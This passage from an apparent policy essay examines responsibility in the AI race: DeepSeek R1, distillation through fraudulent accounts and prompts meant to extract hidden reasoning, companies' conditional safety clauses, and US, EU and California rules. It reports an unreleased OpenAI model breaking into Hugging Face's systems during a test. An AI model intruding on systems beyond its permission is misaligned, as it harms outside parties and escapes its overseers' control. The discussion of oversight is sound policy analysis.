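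Four days later, a Reddit user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He answered that OpenAI would still make better models but would have "less of a lead" than in previous years (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In the clearest case of OpenAI attributing a change to R1, he also said the company would soon show a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, with "credit to r1 for updating us" (eWeek, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*).

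The link between R1 and OpenAI's plans for an open model is weaker. Altman told the same Reddit audience that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but he was answering a question about publishing research. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. By April OpenAI had embraced the idea, and industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that demand from business customers was probably another reason for the shift.

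Amodei had already supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and he used R1 as a new argument for them. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and urged it to compete harder. Neither proposed that the leaders slow down.

### Did DeepSeek choose the harm or only compete?

A follower adds pressure just by getting closer, as in the 2013 model. DeepSeek can fairly say that it added this pressure only by building a good product, and that OpenAI decided how to respond. DeepSeek would deserve blame for closing the gap if it had done so by neglecting safety, but the evidence on that is mixed. In DeepSeek's assessment of its own model, Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and found the model much safer with an added filter.

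A follower can also lower prices. Cheap models reduce the leader's profits, which leaves it with less money for testing and more reason to release early. R1 itself may have taken few valuable customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think newer Chinese models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price.

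Cutting prices is ordinary competition, and customers benefit from it. But a follower is at fault if it can charge less because it skipped precautions that other companies paid for. Just Security makes roughly this accusation against Chinese developers that copy American models, arguing that they avoid paying for safety as well as for computing and engineering.

DeepSeek could have sold access to R1 without publishing the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded. On DeepSeek's own service, a filter checks conversations against a list of keywords and passes suspicious ones to another model for review. Guo and colleagues recommend that other operators do something similar, but DeepSeek can't require them to.

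They also acknowledge that users could retrain a public model to weaken its safeguards, and that R1's reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable. They finished this version of the paper after the launch, but it was already well known before the launch that people could strip the safeguards from open models, so DeepSeek knowingly accepted this risk. Competition alone doesn't explain or excuse that choice, though publishing may still have been right given the benefits of open models.

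### How far behind open models are in late 2026

A leader's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation only until open models catch up with closed ones. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind the closed models, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

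Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. For cyber abilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven.

Open models may also look better on public tests than they really are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

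### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers can catch up partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leader's stronger ones. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google distills its own models to make the small, cheap Gemini Flash series.

A developer can do the same with a competitor's model by sending it questions, keeping the useful answers and training on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing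 models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies traced DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024, shortly before R1. They described fake accounts, resellers that hid their customers' identities, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They also noted that the $5.6 million figure left out the cost of data obtained this way.

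The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. The Chinese officials also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

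The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped. The agencies called it the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had testified in April that it was unlikely to be the main factor. She said distillation can't reproduce a whole model but can help a developer speed up or skip some training stages.

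R1's training gives some support to both sides. Guo and colleagues first built a version called R1-Zero by giving V3's base model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct results in the right format. Its score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method doesn't need a stronger model's answers. But the base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say they didn't deliberately add OpenAI's outputs during the last stage of that initial training, but even so, some of OpenAI's work may have reached R1 through the open web.

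The number of copied exchanges reflects the companies' effort but doesn't measure how much they gained. If American companies learned to block distillation and the gap then widened, that would be better evidence for Washington's explanation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios expected something like this, arguing that the distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time.

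### The leader's part in its followers' speed

A leader that releases a model shortens its own lead, because followers can study the model's answers. Suppose a follower would need five months to match a model it had never seen, but only three if it could study the answers. By releasing the model, the leader gives up two months of its lead. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If the leader then cuts its testing short because the follower is only three months behind, it is responding to pressure it helped to create.

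This weakens the leader's excuse that followers would have reached the same point anyway, because even if they had, it would have been later. But the leader isn't to blame for a follower's fraud. A follower that opens thousands of fake accounts has chosen to deceive, and selling a product to the public doesn't invite that. The leader is responsible for what it could foresee and reasonably prevent, and prevention can harm legitimate customers. Toner warned that stricter checks would block some of them. The three agencies suggested secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, which would harm any customer wrongly suspected.

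Holding a model back also does less good if a rival sells one that is nearly as capable, because followers can learn from the rival's model instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close in capability in late 2026, so no company could have cut followers off by itself.

R1 pushed OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning, which may have made the models easier to copy. OpenAI had hidden that reasoning partly to stop competitors from learning from it, according to Xataka On's *Sam Altman Admits His Vision About Open Source Was Wrong*.

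Leaders and followers also learn from each other. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, including versions of Meta's Llama, and released them for free. By July 2026, prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

### Why followers should be allowed to catch up

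Requiring followers to stay behind would be unfair. OpenAI once trailed Google in research, and Anthropic trailed OpenAI in products. A rule against catching up would have kept both out of the lead. It would also have rewarded whichever company was in front when the rule began, however careless that company was.

Followers also prevent one company from controlling a technology that everyone needs. Altman gave this reason for competing with Google, so OpenAI can hardly reject it when DeepSeek is the competitor. Mozilla makes a similar case for open models, comparing them with the open software that kept one company from controlling access to the web. Its examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

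Amodei replies that it matters who catches up. He wants democracies to stay ahead so that China can't take a commanding lead in AI and other fields. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objects that this amounts to preferring all-powerful American-owned AI to all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. People in other countries may not want either.

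The safety argument for a large lead is that the leader can use the extra time to be careful, and the 2013 model supports this. A real leader might use the time for testing, but it might also use it to build an even more powerful model or secure its hold on the market. It would have to bind itself to using the time for safety before asking followers to stay back.

Regulating how followers catch up is fairer, and the US government has partly taken this approach. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government seemed to want to preserve open AI development, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounted to theft. That policy protects the leaders' property, but it doesn't stop a follower from training a model honestly and then publishing its weights without adequate tests.

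A safety rule would require the same tests of leaders and followers, with stricter tests before anyone publishes a model's weights. The rule would still favour leaders somewhat, because they have more money for testing and followers could no longer save time by skipping it. Leaders could make the rule fairer by sharing their tests and safety methods for free, which would help followers meet the standard without helping them build more powerful models.

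## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

No safety rule binds all AI developers, so the leading ones have written their own policies. Each policy lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company plans to take. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also addressed what happens if their rivals take fewer precautions.

### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

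OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also promises them during development.

One clause deals with a rival that develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and that its own safeguards would then prevent less of the harm. If it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It sets three conditions:

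- It must find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show this.

OpenAI added the clause in April 2025 and listed it among the changes to the framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards.

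In ordinary release decisions, OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't repeat the three conditions for these decisions, so a careless rival could influence one without OpenAI invoking the clause.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to class the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

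### When Anthropic must wait

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own safety plans can differ greatly from the standard it sets out for the industry. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, the company plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. The industry standard calls for a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even someone backed by a powerful state. Anthropic therefore promises to do its own work whatever others do, but its commitment to achieving the result depends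 partly on them. It still promises some results unconditionally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. In a footnote to the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic now describes the promise as having applied regardless of what other developers did, which is a slight overstatement.

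An appendix to the 2026 policy sets out when competitors' conduct creates a duty to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
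| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". No row in the table requires a delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless or secretive, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to.

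### Google's softer wording

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) came closest to making the whole policy conditional on what rivals did. Google warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google set no conditions for deciding that others had not done so.

Google dropped that warning in version 3.0, in September 2025, but kept the reasoning behind it, writing that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The same passage appears in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, from April 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google has since tightened its security levels for three types of dangerous ability.

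Google dropped an explicit condition the same year OpenAI added one. But Google could still easily use its remaining wording to argue for doing less if others do less, and that wording doesn't specify how much less.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals' conduct can change | The strength of safeguards | The duty to delay | Nothing stated, but some precautions lose value |
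| Public notice of a change | Yes | Not in the competitor clauses | Not mentioned |
| A finding that overall risk won't rise | Yes | Not in the competitor clauses | Not mentioned |
| Staying above the rival | Yes | At least level, if all competitors are careful | Not mentioned |

### Three companies with the same clause

Suppose companies A, B and C all adopt OpenAI's clause. A is the leader and C is a follower, but all three sell models that could help with a serious cyberattack. Criminals make 900 attempts to misuse these models. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show how many attempts succeed if the criminals all find the weakest system, and how many succeed if they split evenly among the three.

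| What happens | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | All use the weakest | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 99% | 95% | 90% | 90 | 48 |
| C rushes out a new model | 99% | 95% | 70% | 270 | 108 |
| A and B use the clause | 80% | 75% | 70% | 270 | 225 |
| C repairs its model | 80% | 75% | 90% | 225 | 165 |

C either breaks its own policy or makes a mistake. A and B confirm the problem, announce that they are relaxing their safeguards, and keep them above C's 70%. If the criminals all use C's model anyway, 270 attempts succeed with or without the change. A and B then meet every condition, because they can also truthfully report that they haven't increased the overall risk.

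The damage from A's and B's weaker safeguards appears when C repairs its model, because the criminals then move to B and 225 attempts succeed. If A and B had kept their original safeguards, C's repair would have returned the number to 90. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring safeguards once a rival improves.

If the criminals can't easily switch, A and B's changes immediately raise the number of successful attempts from 108 to 225, so an honest finding on overall risk should stop both companies. The condition therefore depends on each company's own prediction about criminals.

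The promise to stay above the rival prevents further decline. C can't use the clause to go below 70%, because neither A nor B is less careful than C. Without that promise, A and B could drop below C, and C could then cite them to drop again. But the promise only keeps A and B above C, however careless C is.

C doesn't have to catch up with A to have this influence. The High level is fixed, so a follower can reach it months after the leader has passed it, and the clause could then apply to the leader's newer, more powerful model. An open-weight release is especially likely to trigger the clause, because users can remove the model's safeguards.

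The reasoning behind the clause fails for accidents. A criminal who can use C's model may not need A's, but if A's model breaks into another company's computers during a test, the break-in does the same harm however careless C is. One of OpenAI's unreleased models did this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's clause lets it relax safeguards against accidents as well as misuse, and only the condition about overall risk protects the public if it does.

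If all three companies had Anthropic's clauses instead, C could end A's duty to delay by closing the gap, even if it did so carefully. Each company would then have to delay only if it had strong evidence that the other two were careful, so one secretive company would be enough to release the others from the duty. More rivals make the evidence harder to get. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of getting it about any one rival, independently of the others. Its chance of getting it about all of them is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five.

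### Realism or an excuse?

Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. The 2013 race model supports this argument when two close followers would race each other after the leader withdrew, as OpenAI and Google might if Anthropic withdrew.

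Safeguards can also take enough resources to affect who wins. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, and a rival that skips it can use that power to build better models.

A conditional promise might make rivals more careful. If company C knows that companies A and B will respond to a hasty release by speeding up, C gains less from haste. But this works only if C believes the threat and cares about losing its advantage. The people put at risk if all three companies rush their systems also had no say in the arrangement.

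These arguments justify staying in the race better than they justify weakening safeguards. A company can refuse to pause and still block 99% of dangerous requests, unless doing so would force it out of the race. To use its clause about rivals, OpenAI has to show only that the change would do little extra harm, not that keeping its safeguards would force it out.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The obvious objection to a safety promise that lapses under competition is that it is weakest when the public most needs it, which is when a rival is gaining by being careless. When everyone is careful, a company loses little by being careful too and hardly needs a promise.

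That objection is stronger against Google's 2025 warning than against OpenAI's clause, which at least limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards and requires it to announce the change. The objection is right about Anthropic's duty to delay, but Anthropic had a reason for the change. If it would have abandoned an unconditional promise under pressure anyway, a conditional one gives governments and rivals a more accurate idea of what to expect. They can also see from it that voluntary policies won't maintain safety standards in a close race.

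### Should only the leader have to wait?

A leader usually loses less by waiting than a follower does, because it can use up part of its lead without falling behind. Its AI systems may also create most of the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's clause fits this reasoning well, since it calls for the company to use its lead for safety and no longer applies once the lead is gone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the field by being ahead.

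Putting the whole duty on the leader would still be unfair. In the two-team version of the 2013 model, a follower's restraint does at least as much good as the leader's. A follower that races hard can also end the leader's duty without taking on one of its own, and a leader could escape the duty by keeping its lead small. The fairest division would require everyone to take the same minimum precautions, and would also require a leader with time to spare to delay.

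In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing only if it is behind, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it is ahead. If Anthropic is slightly ahead of OpenAI, both could keep their promises and go on racing, because Anthropic can say its lead is too small to require a delay and OpenAI can say it is not far enough behind to step aside.

This was close to the actual situation in November 2026. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. The duty to delay would also require clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, which would be hard to find when an outside estimate put OpenAI only about two months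 behind.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, and Amodei said the wait could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is a large part of a two-month lead, so a company with a narrow lead can evidently do more than its policy clearly requires. But the pause applied to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and a company can continue its research while it holds back a product.

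### Who decides who is ahead?

For now, each company judges for itself how its policy applies. OpenAI's advisory group recommends what to do, its executives decide and a board committee oversees them. The group relies on public evidence to review rivals' safeguards, so a rival with good but secret safeguards could look careless. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Its duty begins only when it has "clear evidence" of a lead, so it can carry on when it is unsure.

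Even the company's own position can be hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than the threshold, a factor of two. According to Zinner, the outside evaluator METR saw a private version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

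Anthropic also removed forecasts about its future models from what METR could publish, saying its redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable precaution in a race, but it means rivals and the public cannot check a judgement that partly determines whether the company must delay. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare them without publishing their secrets. It could also decide that a company must wait unless it shows that it no longer has a lead, rather than only once a lead is proven.

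Companies could agree to accept such an evaluator's decisions, but any of them could later withdraw. Anthropic writes that the best way to apply its industry standards is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It adds that countries should harmonise their rules, or a race to the bottom could start between them.

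## Governments that promote the race and those that regulate it

A company can drop a voluntary policy or reject an evaluator's ruling, but it can't opt out of a law. American laws would matter most, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in the United States. Since 2023 the US government has asked AI developers for reports, urged them to win the race and collected promises from them, but it has not set minimum safety standards. The European Union and California have gone further.

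### From safety reports to "Winning the Race"

President Joe Biden signed the first broad US order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It described AI as holding both "promise and peril". Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as applying mainly to government.

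The order's main demand on companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. A developer had to report alarming results but did not have to stop, because the order set no minimum level of safety.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In July the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, which described a contest for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of limits on selling chips to China. It also covered secure design and the government's response to AI incidents, but it placed no binding safety duties on developers.

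The administration became more cautious in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made voluntary agreements with several developers to test their models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on such testing on 21 May, but cancelled because he feared it would "get in the way" of America's lead, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026).

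Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the order creates no mandatory licensing. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled.

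### What six companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which signed for his AI business. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

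The two-page accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

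The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to these:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

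Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The last promise is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

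The dates make the promises easier to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask a signatory to name its auditor. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and the accord does not limit speed, which is why most of the risk remained in Gan's model. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign the accord. In the two-team version of the 2013 race model, a safety floor works by restraining the follower, so an agreement that leaves out many followers loses much of the benefit.

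### Three bills that would bind developers

Congress had passed no general safety law for advanced AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder.

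On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals then pending. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
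| Who tests models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Release | Government can block it | Needs approval first | Government can block it |
| Limits on the pace of AI | Regulator can require them | None | None |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already find the voluntary reviews hard to refuse. But a president can more easily relax an informal system, or use it against a company he dislikes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the June order could be used against disfavoured companies, since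 Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the race itself. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources it puts into developing them, and could require human oversight of AI research. CAISI could also impose the same limits on every developer, so a company that slowed down would not be overtaken by an American rival. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Companies would also face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

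However, most of the act would take effect 18 months after becoming law. If it became law on 1 January 2027, that would be July 2028, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to stop a model. The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of all three proposals, but Trump could veto any of them.

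### Attempts to override state laws

Congress debated federal rules and also considered stopping the states from making their own. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

Later proposals offered some federal protection in exchange for overriding state laws. A House draft in June 2026 would have required outside audits and incident reports, but would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. In July, the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork"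 of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on companies, but would also have overridden state laws.

The case for one national rule is reasonable. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Fifty sets of rules could also burden a small follower more than a leader with a large legal department. But these arguments only justify replacing state laws with a federal law that is at least as strong. A government that removes state protections without replacing them is responsible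 for more than a failure to act. Dozens of advocacy groups took a similar position in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### The binding laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documents, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

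Developers have some freedom in how they meet these duties, but the European Commission can demand changes or order a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power only on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules.

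The Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, including those that publish the weights of systemic-risk models. DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore face the same duties there, which is roughly what a fair minimum safety standard requires. But a developer can avoid many of these duties by keeping a model out of Europe, and the most capable models may be used inside a company for months before they go on sale.

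California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must publish a safety policy and follow it. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

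*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies claim. The evidence this produces can inform stricter laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

This approach makes a company's promises enforceable, but only as the company wrote them. OpenAI's policy allows it to weaken safeguards in response to a careless rival, and SB 53 does not forbid that clause. A company can also rewrite its policy, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

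California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to take precautions that no statute specifies.

| Measure | Binding in December 2026? | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | No, revoked | Reports on training and safety tests |
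| June 2026 executive order | No | Government access before release |
| White House accord | No | Controls, audits and board oversight |
| Three bills in Congress | No, not yet law | Testing, with government power to block models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published safety policy and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU market | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

### Three roles a state can play

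A state is a bystander when it could set rules but doesn't. It doesn't speed up the race itself, so it starts with a duty to act and is to blame only if it ignores clear warnings for long enough that it could have acted on them. Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, describes such a failure in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He writes that he had heard about threats to humanity from AI "for years", and doubts that everyone in Congress had been listening. By late 2026, after several companies' models had broken into outside systems, no member could claim ignorance. A small country with no AI companies is a bystander too, but it has less of a duty because it could do much less.

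A government that urges companies to go faster is responsible for what that adds to the race. The Trump administration's slogans matter as well as its policies. In September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A company that believes this will see a rival's success as a disaster, which raises enmity between companies and, in the 2013 model, increases the risk.

A government can promote AI without promoting a race. Funding AI research on cancer, for example, gives foreign rivals little reason to cut their safety testing. A government is to blame when it asks for speed at the expense of precautions, as the White House arguably did when it cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. A state may also gain military power, tax revenue and prestige from the speed it encourages, and these gains strengthen its duty to pay for protection against the resulting harm.

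Governments' third role is as competitors. A state that fears falling behind another can make much the same excuse as a company in a race, that holding back alone would hurt it and achieve little. It has a responsibility to test whether that is true by offering restraint that the other side can verify and by taking similar offers seriously. Rivalry is an excuse only for the risks it forces a state to take. For example, fear of China might explain why the US would not halt AI development, but not why companies should be free to keep serious accidents secret.

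The same state can play all three roles. In the US, Congress has mostly been a bystander and the White House a promoter, and both see themselves as competing with China. The EU regulates AI but also subsidises large computing centres to catch up. China promotes its AI industry and requires security assessments for many public chatbots, though those rules mainly cover what the chatbots say.

### Do states bear the most responsibility?

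The main argument for holding states primarily responsible is that only they can bind every company in a market, so that none loses its place by slowing down. Antitrust law strengthens this argument because it may stop companies from agreeing to slow down together. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop safety standards, but the president's signature on it doesn't change antitrust law. If a government forbids companies to solve a problem together, it has a stronger duty to solve the problem itself.

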